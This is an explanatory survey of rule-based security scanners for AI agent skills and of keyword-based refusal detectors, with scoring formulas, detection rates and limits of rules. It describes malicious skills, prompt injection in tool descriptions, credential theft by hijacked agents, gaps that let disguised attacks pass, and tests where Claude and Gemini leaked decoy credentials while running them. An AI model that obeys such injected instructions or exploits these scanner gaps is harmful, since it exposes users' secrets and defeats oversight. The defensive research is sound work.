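# Limits of rule-based AI security scanners: meaning, ethics and language-model judges

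## What rule-based AI security scanners inspect and report

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by opening files, running commands and calling web services. Developers extend agents with components written by other people, such as agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with its own privileges, so a stranger's skill can access whatever the agent can, including passwords and private documents.

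Public hubs distribute skills much as app stores distribute apps. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, in which attackers spread hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the hub for the OpenClaw agent. Another hub, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files, far more than people could review by hand. Many hubs therefore run automatic scanners.

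A rule-based scanner derives its verdict from fixed patterns, data-flow checks, lists and score thresholds. Most skill scanners use static analysis, which examines code or text without running it. A prominent example is SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that the hubs ClawHub and skillmd.com both run on submitted skills.

### Scanning components and checking behaviour

Component scanners check a component before anyone uses it. Besides skills, they cover prompts, ordinary code and tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server with clean code can still be dangerous, because the model reads each tool's description and may obey instructions hidden there. According to the overview in *SkillSecurer* (2026), Snyk Agent Scan covers agent configurations, MCP servers and skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner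 concentrates on skills, as does SkillsMetric, an academic detector that combines pattern counts with data-flow checks.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026) tested three conventional code scanners (Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code) on 100 agent skills, half of them vulnerable. The scanners found between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills but none of the prompt injections (text meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its own).

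The other type of check happens at runtime. Some runtime checks compare a proposed command, file path or network address with a policy before the agent acts. Others examine the model's response before the user receives it. In addition to SkillSpector, NVIDIA offers products for this stage: NeMo Guardrails, a library of policy controls, and OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox with limited access to files and networks.

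Component scanners and runtime checks rely on different evidence. A component scanner can inspect every file, including code that would rarely run, but it has no record of the code running. *SkillSentry* (2026) points out that evidence from files alone does not establish that a harmful path is reachable or that the skill would cause the harm. A runtime check can inspect the actual command and destination, but only for the paths the agent takes.

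### Five types of rule

Both families draw on the same small stock of techniques. Most of the examples below correspond to rules in SkillSpector.

| Rule type | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | Matches a pattern of characters in text | Flag the phrase "never refuse" in a skill's instructions |
| YARA signature | Matches strings or bytes typical of known malware | Flag a file that contains markers of cryptocurrency-mining software |
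| Syntax-tree check | Parses code and looks for a particular construction | Flag a Python call to `eval()`, which runs text as code |
| Taint analysis | Traces data from a sensitive source through transformations to a risky destination | Flag a script that reads an access key and passes it to a network request |
| Allow or deny list | Compares a name with permitted or forbidden entries | Flag a software package that a public database lists as vulnerable |

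These techniques differ in how much of the code's structure they use. A regular expression for `eval` matches the word in comments as well as in commands, whereas a syntax-tree check distinguishes the two because the parser has already separated comments from code. Taint analysis also checks whether a particular piece of data reaches a particular place. Some scanners use a simpler substitute for taint analysis. The community tool skillscan-security, which Yang and colleagues tested, has "chain rules" that flag a package when it contains both access to a secret and network communication.

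Lists can also stop a scanner from reporting something. Cisco's *Architecture* page describes allowlists for hidden files, settings that disable a rule or change its severity, and three ready-made policies (strict, balanced and permissive). Two organisations running the same software can therefore get different verdicts on the same skill.

### SkillSpector's static pass

SkillSpector inspects a skill without executing it. It accepts a folder, a zip file, a single instruction file or the address of a code repository. According to NVIDIA's *Skillspector Development Guide*, the program first copies the material to a local folder if necessary, lists the files, and extracts the skill's name, description and other metadata. About twenty analysers then examine the material in parallel. Eleven match text patterns, and others parse Python code, trace data flows or apply YARA signatures.

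A May 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation listed 64 patterns in 16 categories, a figure some later articles still repeat. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* now lists 68 patterns in 17 categories. The additions are three rules against text that tries to stop an agent from refusing requests, and one more check on Python code. The actual number is probably higher than 68, because NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026) added a rule numbered SC8 against compiled Python files, while the published list for that category stops at SC6.

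Software auditors would recognize many of the patterns, such as dependencies with known flaws or commands that download a script and immediately run it. Others exist only because a skill is also a prompt. One rule flags a skill whose trigger phrase duplicates a built-in command, because the agent might load the skill when the user meant the built-in command. Another detects directives written in invisible characters. A group of rules compares the permissions a skill declares with the capabilities its code uses, and flags undeclared capabilities and unused permissions.

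NVIDIA acknowledges that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English and cannot analyse encrypted code, compiled code or text in images.

### From findings to a recommendation

Each match becomes a finding with a severity, and each severity carries points. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation assigns 50 points to a critical finding, 25 to a high one, 10 to a medium one and 5 to a low one. If the package contains executable scripts, SkillSpector multiplies the sum by 1.3. With *c*, *h*, *m* and *l* for the number of findings at each level, the score is

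score = *k* × (50*c* + 25*h* + 10*m* + 5*l*), where *k* is 1.3 with executable scripts and 1 without,

on a scale that ends at 100. A score up to 20 yields the recommendation "safe", a score from 21 to 50 yields "caution", and anything above 50 yields "do not install".

Two high-severity findings in a text-only skill add up to 50, and SkillSpector recommends caution. If the package also contains a Python script, the same two findings give 65, which is above the range for that recommendation, as Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* walk-through also notes. The multiplier applies when the package contains a file with an extension such as .py or .sh, even if neither finding concerns that file.

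The published formula does not reproduce every score. NVIDIA's sample report gives 78 points to a package with a script and two high-severity findings, but the formula gives 65. Since version 2.9.4, NVIDIA has adjusted the minimum score for high-impact findings, so the total may not be a simple sum.

The user receives the score and a list of findings, each with the rule that matched, the file and line, a confidence figure and an explanation. ClawHub shows part of this publicly. Its page for *Repo Explainer*, a skill that explains code repositories, displays a medium-severity finding for a call that starts another program, next to a function that clones the repository. For automated use, SkillSpector also returns an exit code, which is 1 for scores above 50 and 0 for both "safe" and "caution" results. NVIDIA suggests a warning for "caution" results, but lets whoever sets up the gate decide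 how strict it is.

### The optional language-model pass

An LLM judge is a language model that receives an artifact and criteria and returns a safety verdict. SkillSpector can run such a judge after its rules if the user connects it to a model provider. With the command-line option `--no-llm`, it runs only the static pass.

Accounts differ on what the model reads. According to Help Net Security, it reads the flagged code in context, drops false positives and writes explanations. The repository suggests that it reads more than the flagged code. NVIDIA's development guide specifies one model call per file, or several for files that are too long, and NVIDIA warns users that file contents go to the provider. Yang and colleagues, who studied the source code, describe two stages. In the first, three analysers inspect each file for particular threats, including prompt injection and mismatches between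 declared and implemented behaviour. In the second, another model call checks all findings, from both rules and models, against the file's contents and keeps those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6.

The model can therefore add findings that no rule produced and delete ones that rules did, and both changes affect the score. The public listing for ClawHub's *Spec Miner*, a skill that documents legacy software, includes an added finding of a mismatch between description and behaviour, at low severity and 82% confidence. NVIDIA marks that pattern as one that needs a language model.

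### Four measures of error

Yang and colleagues tested SkillSpector's static pass on 1,477 skills whose status they knew, and counted a "do not install" recommendation as a flag.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 461 | 425 | 886 |
| Harmless skills | 102 | 489 | 591 |
| Total | 563 | 914 | 1,477 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that a scanner flags, here 461 of 886, or 52%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 102 of 591, or 17%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 461 of 563, or 82%. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are harmful, here 886 of 1,477, or 60%. The cases were clearer than those found on a hub, because Yang and colleagues excluded wild skills with uncertain intent and well-meant skills with potentially harmful behaviour.

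No single measure is enough to judge a scanner. In the same test, ClawHub's in-house rule engine had perfect precision because it flagged none of the 591 harmless skills, but it caught only 7% of the malicious ones.

Precision also depends on the base rate, and a test collection usually has a far higher share of malicious items than a real hub. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. If SkillSpector's static pass had the same recall and false-positive rate on those skills, it would flag about 82 of the 157 malicious ones and almost 17,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 200 would be correct. There may be more malicious skills than the survey confirmed, but precision would be below 5% even with ten times as many.

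The same caution applies to NVIDIA's statement that the language-model pass raises precision to about 87%, because NVIDIA gives no base rate. Yang and colleagues measured 86% to 94% with the pass switched on, depending on the model, so the claim is plausible for a collection in which most skills are malicious, but it can't be used to estimate precision on a hub where hardly any are.

### Why developers use rules

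Speed is the most obvious reason to use rules. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector's static pass took an average of one second per skill. With a language model, the average rose to between 20 and 160 seconds. Three of the four static configurations finished within four seconds, while the fourth, skillscan-security, needed 25.

Static scans also use no model tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. A SkillSpector scan with a language model cost between $0.003 and $0.16 at the market prices Yang and colleagues used. Scanning four million skills would cost roughly $13,000 with the cheapest model and $650,000 with the most expensive, and a hub would pay again whenever an author published an update. Static scans also keep file contents on the user's machine, although SkillSpector still sends software package names and versions to OSV.dev, a public vulnerability database.

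Rules produce the same result for the same input, except when the vulnerability database gains a new entry for a package that was previously clean. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector three times with the language model Qwen3.6, its verdict changed for between 12% and 57% of skills, depending on the collection. A developer has little to act on if an unedited skill passes one scan and fails the next.

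Rules are also hard to manipulate through the text they scan. That text consists partly of instructions to language models, so NVIDIA includes protections against manipulation in its judge's prompt. Regular expressions need no such protection because they don't follow instructions.

People can audit a rule's findings. A developer who disputes one can look up the rule, go to the line and see what matched. If the finding is accurate but acceptable, NVIDIA's SkillSpector lets the developer record it in a file of known findings, so later scans report only new ones. If the rule is wrong, its maintainers can fix it. *SkillSpector v2.5.3* (2026), for instance, corrected a rule that had raised false alarms on `RegExp.exec`, an ordinary JavaScript call that searches text and shares part of its name with a command for running code.

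## How a rule-based scan reaches its verdict

The verdict on a skill depends on how the scanner adds its findings together, so looking up a rule explains one finding but not the verdict. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives this arithmetic for its own scanner, along with detection rates for 16 types of attack. None of the hubs Yang and colleagues surveyed runs the SkillsMetric scanner, but it is a useful example because readers can follow its verdicts from the file to the final number.

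### Five stages and one score

SkillsMetric reads a skill's main instruction file, SKILL.md, and any scripts that come with it. It checks them in five stages, each of which produces its own score.

| Stage | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pattern density | Matches for more than 50 regular expressions (`exec`, `curl`, paths to credentials and so on), relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
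| 2. Statistical anomaly | How far the distribution of bytes departs from that of harmless skills | 0.20 |
| 3. Taint analysis | Chains from a sensitive source through a transformation to a risky destination | 0.30 |
| 4. Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software packages | 0.15 |
| 5. Capability mismatch | Network or file access that the skill's description does not declare | 0.10 |

The statistical stage is meant to catch hidden payloads, because encoded or encrypted data has a different distribution of bytes from prose or ordinary code. It calculates five measures, including entropy (how unpredictable the bytes are) and how well the text compresses, and compares each with a baseline from harmless skills. The import stage checks combinations of packages because a single package is rarely suspicious. Many Python scripts use `urllib` for web requests, `base64` for encoding or `os`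 for access to the operating system, but a script that loads all three deserves a closer look.

The final score is a weighted sum plus a bonus:

*S* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.20*s*₂ + 0.30*s*₃ + 0.15*s*₄ + 0.10*s*₅ + bonus,

where *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the stage scores in the order of the table. The bonus is 5 points if two stages fire and 10 if three or more do. The statistical stage doesn't count towards the bonus, since random-looking content usually triggers the pattern stage as well. The total runs from 0 to 100. The weights add up to 0.90, so if the stage scores use the same scale, the stages supply at most 90 points and the bonus the remaining 10.

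SkillsMetric flags a skill that scores 25 points or more. Scores below 10 count as safe and scores from 10 to 24 as low risk. Medium risk starts at 25, high risk at 45 and critical risk at 70.

Under the scanner's weights, only a complete taint chain can trigger a flag by itself, though Chen and colleagues don't spell this out. A complete chain earns the maximum stage score, which is worth 30 points, while no other stage can contribute more than 20. Any attack that doesn't move data from a source to a destination therefore has to show up in at least two stages before SkillsMetric flags it.

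Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand. Taint analysis has the highest weight because complete chains are rare in harmless code, and capability mismatch has the lowest because skill authors declare capabilities inconsistently. The scores are added rather than multiplied because many attacks leave traces in only one or two stages, and a product would be zero whenever one stage found nothing. Chen and colleagues based the weights partly on the malicious skills they later used for testing, so the detection rates may be somewhat too high.

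Other scanners turn findings into verdicts differently. According to Yang and colleagues, Cisco's Skill Scanner blocks a skill if it has even one finding of high or critical severity. Under its strict policy, skillscan-security ignores findings with a confidence below 0.75, then blocks the skill if a designated rule has matched or the combined score reaches 70. Yang and colleagues found that one of the recurring failures was a detector finding the malicious behaviour but rating its severity too low to block the skill.

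### Stolen credentials and a deleted folder

Suppose a skill contains a script that reads an access key from a file, encodes it and sends it to a web address. Taint analysis finds the complete chain and adds 30 points, which puts the skill over the threshold. The key's file path and the network call also match regular expressions, and the script needs an unusual combination of packages. Because three stages have found something, the scan adds a 10-point bonus, bringing the total to 40 before any points from the pattern and import stages. Chen and colleagues suggest blocking a skill automatically at 45, so five more points would be enough.

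Suppose a Python script deletes the user's project folder and everything in it with one call to `shutil.rmtree`. The script sends nothing over the network, so taint analysis finds no chain. It uses only Python's standard library, so the imports look normal, and it contains no encoded data. Regular expressions could match the deletion command, but Chen and colleagues left that pattern out because deletion is so common in harmless scripts that it would cause many false alarms.

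They don't explain why the fifth stage also finds nothing, even though it checks for undeclared file access. A full score there would have added only 10 points anyway. The destructive script therefore gets no points for the deletion, just like a script that clears old build files with the same call. The two scripts differ only in what the folder contains and whether the user wanted it deleted, neither of which is in the code.

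### Detection rates by type of attack

Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric on 2,000 harmless and 266 malicious skills. The harmless ones came from SkillMD-138K, a public collection of real skills, and 400 of them included scripts. Chen and colleagues built the malicious ones themselves. They made 199 by inserting attacks into real harmless skills, wrote 50 from scratch, and added 17 aimed at particular gaps such as social engineering.

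| Type of attack | Group | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Code | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Steganography (data hidden in other data) | Code | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| RSA-encrypted payload | Code | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| Plain dangerous command | Code | 24 of 29 | 83% |
| XOR-encoded text | Code | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Encoded payload | Code | 13 of 29 | 45% |
| Binary execution | Code | 8 of 19 | 42% |
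| Remote script | Code | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| Resource abuse | System | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Persistent backdoor | System | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Environment manipulation | System | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Host destruction | System | 0 of 11 | 0% |
| Supply chain | Semantic | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Social engineering | Semantic | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Semantic | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Split module | Semantic | 1 of 3 | 33% |

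Chen and colleagues conclude that static analysis works for attacks that leave structural traces, such as odd byte distributions or data-flow chains, and fails when normal code serves an abnormal purpose. The top and bottom rows of the table support this, but the middle rows fit less well. Remote scripts are a code-level attack, yet SkillsMetric caught a smaller share of them than of prompt injections. Overall, it flagged 68% of the code-level attacks, 35% of the system-level ones and 50% of the semantic ones.

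Even the 42% for prompt injection probably overstates how well SkillsMetric handles harmful instructions. The five examples it caught contained blocks of code, and the scanner reacted to the code. A prompt injection written only in natural language has no code for it to react to.

Most of the categories are too small to give precise detection rates. At the 95% confidence level, a result of 0 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. For prompt injection, the range is about 15% to 72%. The perfect score for supply-chain attacks is based on two skills and is compatible with a true rate as low as 16%. The result for data exfiltration is more precise, with a range of roughly 76% to 99%. For host destruction, there is at least a reason to expect a very low rate, because the design leaves out the only rule that could easily catch it.

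The malicious skills were also easier to find than some real ones would be because, as Chen and colleagues admit, they lack the disguise a determined attacker would use. Disguised malicious skills have passed many static scanners, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

### Two figures for precision

Over the whole test, SkillsMetric had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen malicious skill had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. At the threshold of 25, it flagged 166 of the 266 malicious skills, a recall of 62.4%. Precision was 63.4%, which implies 96 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless skills, or a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

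Chen and colleagues also report a five-fold cross-validation, which divides a collection into five parts and tests on each in turn. Recall hardly changed, at 62.2%, but precision rose to 89.4%. They don't explain the difference, and its source is unclear, because a fixed formula with a fixed threshold gives a skill the same verdict whichever part it is in.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would normally reduce recall too. A different mix of skills fits the numbers better, because it would change precision but not recall. With 400 harmless skills instead of 2,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 90%. This explanation is a guess, since Chen and colleagues don't mention a different mix. For now, 63.4% is the safer precision figure, because it comes from the threshold and collection they describe. The abstract uses the more favourable cross-validation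 result, giving an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 73.4%.

### A scan of 138,133 public skills

Chen and colleagues ran SkillsMetric on all 138,133 skills in SkillMD-138K at 142 skills per second, or about 16 minutes in total. They scanned only the SKILL.md files because GitHub's request limits made it impractical to download every script.

Most scores were very low, with a median of 2.58. SkillsMetric flagged 2,414 skills, or 1.75%. When Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring skills by hand, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as penetration-testing skills and antivirus scanners. These tools need the commands, network calls and credential paths that the scanner treats as signs of danger. Chen and colleagues saw no widespread, overt malice in the SKILL.md files, though malicious code usually sits in the scripts, which they did not scan.

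The paper describes the 1.75% as a lower bound on the true prevalence of risky content. The figure is not a lower bound on the prevalence of malicious skills, because so many of the top hits were harmless.

The missing scripts also affect the threshold. Chen and colleagues chose 25 because 95% of public skills scored below 16.77, but those scores came from text alone, and scripts add content that can trigger the scanner's rules. Their test included 1,600 harmless text-only skills and 400 harmless skills with scripts, and 96 of these 2,000 raised false alarms. If the text-only skills were flagged at the 1.75% rate seen in the scan, they account for about 28 of the 96. The other 68 would come from the skills with scripts, a false-positive rate of about 17%. This is an estimate, since Chen and colleagues don't give separate figures, but an operator who scans full packages can expect far more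 than 1.75% of them to be flagged.

### Two language models run the malicious skills

Chen and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison with language models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro act as agents and run malicious skills in an isolated container with decoy credentials. Claude received 150 code-level examples. Gemini later received all 266 malicious skills, but 30 of its runs failed for technical reasons. The direct comparison covers the seven attack types that both models faced, and Chen and colleagues regard it as illustrative because the inputs differed.

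Claude showed awareness of the threat in 69.3% of cases and Gemini in 29.6%. SkillsMetric's average detection rate for the same seven attack types was 67.5%, close to Claude's, but the two did well on different attacks. SkillsMetric flagged 83% of plain dangerous commands, while Claude showed awareness in only 32% of those cases. For binary execution, SkillsMetric flagged 42% and Claude showed awareness in 84%.

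Chen and colleagues measured awareness by looking for words such as "malicious", "payload", "credential" or "warning" in the model's output. An agent might write "credential" while describing a routine step, so some of the apparent awareness may be ordinary narration. Awareness also did not always stop an agent from continuing with the task, and outright refusals by Claude were much rarer, at 11.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore also planted a unique marker in the decoy credentials and checked whether it left the container, which happened in 1 of Claude's 150 runs and 12 of Gemini's 236. The marker test is more informative because it records an actual leak.

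### Keyword detectors on model responses

Matching words in a language model's output is a common way to decide whether the model behaved safely. It is usually done in a vulnerability scanner, a tool that sends a model many prompts designed to elicit forbidden output. A component called an evaluator decides whether each attack succeeded, and the scanner reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as successful.

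MitigationBypass is a typical keyword evaluator. It belongs to garak, an open-source scanner associated with NVIDIA, and searches responses for phrases taken from messages in which ChatGPT declined requests or added a caution. If a response contains any of these phrases, MitigationBypass counts the attack as a failure. Otherwise, it counts the attack as a success and reports a vulnerability.

This procedure relies on two assumptions that are regularly wrong: that a response with a refusal phrase is a refusal, and that a response without one is harmful.

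A refusal phrase can appear in a response that complies. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a response stating that the model was willing to produce "unethical content". The evaluator found the word "unethical" and recorded a refusal.

Long lists make such accidents more likely. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested a widely used list of 37 phrases. The list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "never", "is not", "I must" and "Hello!", which could appear in almost any answer. Models also put cautions before answers they then give in full. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which used a language model with written criteria to classify responses, counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance because the response still contains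 the harmful material.

The opposite error occurs when a model refuses in words that are not on the list or changes the subject. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* counts a reply as a refusal if it consists of cautious remarks and gives the user nothing to act on, whatever its wording.

A response can be harmless without being a refusal. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that the story was false. Another model said it would explain how to make a bomb, then gave a recipe for sauce. Keyword matching would count the joke as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, although it could hardly mislead anyone.

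### How often keyword detectors are wrong

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues compared the open-source scanners garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. Garak had the highest error rate in recognising successful attacks, at 37%. Giskard and PyRIT, which used language models as evaluators, were more reliable overall, though they also made mistakes.

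Garak has changed since then, but a more recent test found a similar problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined version 0.13.2, in which 82% of the built-in evaluators were rule-based. Garak's default evaluator for each attack and the language model Grok-4.1 judged the same set of about 23,000 responses from three models, so any difference in the attack success rate came from the evaluators. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

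To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Across the 22 categories, garak's default evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. One of the largest gaps was for attacks that ask for malware, where the default evaluators matched the reference in 21% of cases, compared with 95% for Grok-4.1.

Using a language model as the reference may bias the results in favour of another language model, since the two could make the same errors. Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against 200 labels by a human annotator and found 93% agreement, which makes it unlikely that shared errors explain the whole gap. However, the annotator was the paper's first author, and 200 labels across 25 categories is only a few per category.

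Rules were more accurate than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. In the category for antivirus and spam signatures, for example, the default evaluators were right every time, while Grok-4.1 was right in 98% of cases. A fixed pattern suits this task because success means that a known string appears in the output. Accuracy was highest, at just under 90%, when Erez and colleagues replaced 17 of the default evaluators and kept the rest.

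*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 refusal phrases against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged as refusals, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A scanner that used this list the way MitigationBypass does would report each of those 41 safe responses as a vulnerability.

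Wan and colleagues applied their list of 37 phrases to 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. A human annotator had judged 48 of the responses to be successful attacks. Keyword matching found 41 of these and wrongly counted 27 other responses as successes. Its results matched the annotator's on almost 97% of the responses, mostly because few attacks worked. However, 40% of the 68 successes it reported were wrong, and it put the attack success rate at 6.5%, compared with 4.6% by the annotator's count.

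Keyword matching can also underestimate how often an attack succeeds. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues used an attack that suppresses refusal inside the model, so most responses complied. Keyword matching gave success rates of 76.5% and 83.1% for the two models, while the language-model judge that had agreed best with the human labels earlier gave 86.5% and 91.3%. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so the true rates are unknown. But long compliant answers are likely to include "never" or "is not", which would explain why keyword matching gave lower figures.

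A single annotator labelled the responses in this study, and what counted as harmful depended partly on definition. For requests about weapons or hacking, the annotator counted any response that offered steps towards the goal as harmful, even if the steps would not work. Fake news counted only if it could cause harm. Keyword matching doesn't use the request, so it can't apply a standard that changes with it.

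Mistakes about refusals matter outside attack testing too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how often language models refuse legitimate requests from people defending computer networks. It used regular expressions to find refusals in 2,390 responses and reported a rate of 12.2%. The patterns included ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings, so an answer that helped the user but opened with a warning could count as a refusal. This mistake makes a model look less helpful than it is, whereas in an attack test it would make the model look safer than it is.

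Researchers continue to use keyword detectors despite these errors. Of the 76 papers on attack testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 14 used them, some alongside other methods. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases as its main measure to classify about 215,000 responses, because the list was free, instantaneous and always gave the same result. The paper acknowledges errors in both directions and also reports a language-model judge's verdicts. Garak now also offers a small classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to recognise refusals without a fixed list of phrases.

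## Whether more rules can close the gap

When a scanner misses an attack because nobody has written a rule for it, its maintainers can solve the problem by adding one. But sometimes the harmful action matches a legitimate one in everything the scanner checks, as with the two scripts that delete a folder with `shutil.rmtree`, so any rule that stops the harmful action also stops the legitimate one.

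### Lexical and semantic threats

*AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) sorts harmful actions along this line. AgentTrust is a runtime check on the actions an agent proposes, such as shell commands, database queries and software installations, and it returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review by a person. Version 1 appeared in May 2026 and version 2, which introduces the division, in June.

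A lexical threat is a harmful action recognisable by a stable token or pattern, such as a command that deletes everything from the root of the file system or a private key written into source code. Legitimate actions rarely contain these tokens or patterns, so a regular expression can catch the threat with few false alarms.

A semantic threat is an action made harmful by its purpose, destination, scope or context. For example, an agent may use `curl`, a standard command for sending data over the web, to send usage statistics (telemetry) to the team's monitoring service. A hijacked agent may use the same command to send stolen passwords to an attacker. A rule that blocks `curl` blocks both the theft and its benign twin, the telemetry request.

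Yang claims that rules "by construction" can't separate semantic threats from their benign twins, no matter how many someone writes. He also assumes that attackers can choose how an action is worded, for instance by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads, so they can make a theft look routine.

### Why twins get the same verdict

A rule's verdict on an action depends only on what the rule checks, such as whether the text contains `curl` and whether it names a password file. If two actions match on everything the rule checks, it must give them the same verdict, even if one is theft and the other telemetry.

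Now take all the actions that share one value of φ, and let *p* be the share of them that is harmful. A rule that allows them all is wrong in a share *p* of cases. A rule that blocks them all is wrong in a share 1 − *p*. So the error is at least

min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Blocking at random doesn't help. If the rule blocks a random share *q* of these actions, its expected error is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which lies between the error of blocking them all (1 − *p*) and the error of allowing them all (*p*). It also catches a share *q* of the harmful actions and blocks the same share of the harmless ones, so recall within the group equals the false-positive rate for any *q*.

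Suppose a rule cannot distinguish between 1,000 uploads, 20 of which carry stolen data. Its lowest possible error rate is 2%, which it achieves by allowing every upload, so it can have a low error rate and still miss all 20 thefts. To catch half the thefts, it would also have to block about 490 of the 980 legitimate uploads.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a general limit on rulebooks that combine yes-or-no tests with AND, OR and NOT. Such a rulebook can perfectly separate permitted from forbidden behaviour only if every permitted case differs from every forbidden case on at least one test. In his example, each test checks whether a whole number is at least some cutoff. No finite set of these tests can pick out the even numbers, because all numbers above the highest cutoff give the same answers. Adding more cutoffs leaves the same problem,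 which a single test for evenness would solve.

So new rules help if they check something that differs between the twins. New combinations of the old checks don't.

This derivation applies whether or not the verdict comes from a rule, so a language-model judge that received only φ(*a*) would have the same minimum error. Its advantage has to come from receiving more of the action or its context, or from general knowledge about what it receives. That knowledge helps only where the actions differ somewhere in the judge's input. For example, a model's training may let it distinguish a monitoring company's web address from another address, but that doesn't help it tell apart two requests to the same address.

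### Which twins are really identical

Yang illustrates the semantic class with five pairs of actions and describes the two actions in each pair as having the same surface. The last column below applies the derivation to each pair to find where a rule could detect a difference.

| Harmless action | Harmful action | Possible difference for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| `curl` sends anonymous statistics to the team's monitoring service | `curl` sends cloud credentials to an attacker's server | The host, or the name of the credentials file |
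| `curl` uploads a finished program to the company's approved storage | `curl` uploads stolen secrets to the same storage | Not the host, but perhaps the folder |
| A database query reads up to 100 rows | A query copies the whole user table to an outside program | The copy command in the query |
| `kubectl` reads a stored secret to repair a failing service | `kubectl` reads the same secret to steal it | None in the command |
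| `npm` installs a well-known package | `npm` installs a malicious package with a similar name | The package name, if a list includes it |

`kubectl` controls Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of computers, and `npm` installs JavaScript packages. Only the `kubectl` pair can be identical character for character. Yang notes that no function of the text can separate two identical texts, so neither a regular expression nor a language model can tell them apart from the text alone.

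A list of approved destinations distinguishes the uploads in the first pair, so rules can catch that theft if someone supplies the list. The same list fails on the second pair, where it lets the theft through as approved traffic. The company could also list approved folders, which would distinguish those uploads unless the attacker can write to an approved folder.

The two database queries differ in a visible command. Yang replies that an attacker could extract the table in many other ways that a ban on one command would miss. That's a good reason to expect gaps in coverage, but it doesn't make the two queries identical.

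"By construction" is therefore correct for a fixed set of checks but too strong for rules in general. Whether a rule can distinguish a particular theft from legitimate activity depends on which facts the rule receives and how the attacker behaves. A list of approved destinations easily catches a careless thief who sends data to an unknown server, but not one who uses the approved storage. Both thefts count as semantic threats under Yang's definition.

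### From 22 rules to 170

Yang's paper on version 1, *AgentTrust* (2026), reports how accuracy on a fixed set of 300 actions changed as the number of rules grew. AgentTrust gave the correct verdict for 44.3% of the actions with 22 rules, 94.0% with 68, 97.7% with 86 and 97.0% with 170. Some of the gain came from broader patterns and software fixes rather than additional rules.

Many of the 300 actions had close harmless counterparts. For example, one action displays an ordinary README file and another displays a file of passwords. One deletes a folder of downloaded packages and another deletes the whole disk. Rules worked well on these actions because a file name or path was enough to distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The later scores also reflect four rules that match made-up attacker domains from the test set, such as evil.com. Without those four rules, accuracy was 95.0%.

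Yang compiled a second set of 630 actions after freezing the rules. When an action exposed a missing rule, he added the rule and kept the action in the set. AgentTrust's accuracy of 95.4% on this set shows that maintainers can repair known gaps. The paper does not present the figure as a result on unseen attacks.

Rules can miss fewer dangerous actions when the text is better prepared. Version 1 rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form before applying its patterns. On the same set, switching off this step without changing the rules raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.4% to 15.7%. The rewriting changes φ, so the rules can distinguish actions they otherwise could not.

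Version 2 added a third set of 189 actions that Yang had not used to develop the rules. The 170 rules gave the correct verdict on 48.1% of these actions. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 22.4% of the harmless ones.

### The added-rules test

To find out whether more rules would help, Yang wrote another set by hand for cloud services, Kubernetes and the pipelines that build and deploy software. He used separate development examples to write them, then tested them on the 189 held-out actions. AgentTrust already had rules for many of these services, so the test measures what writing more rules adds.

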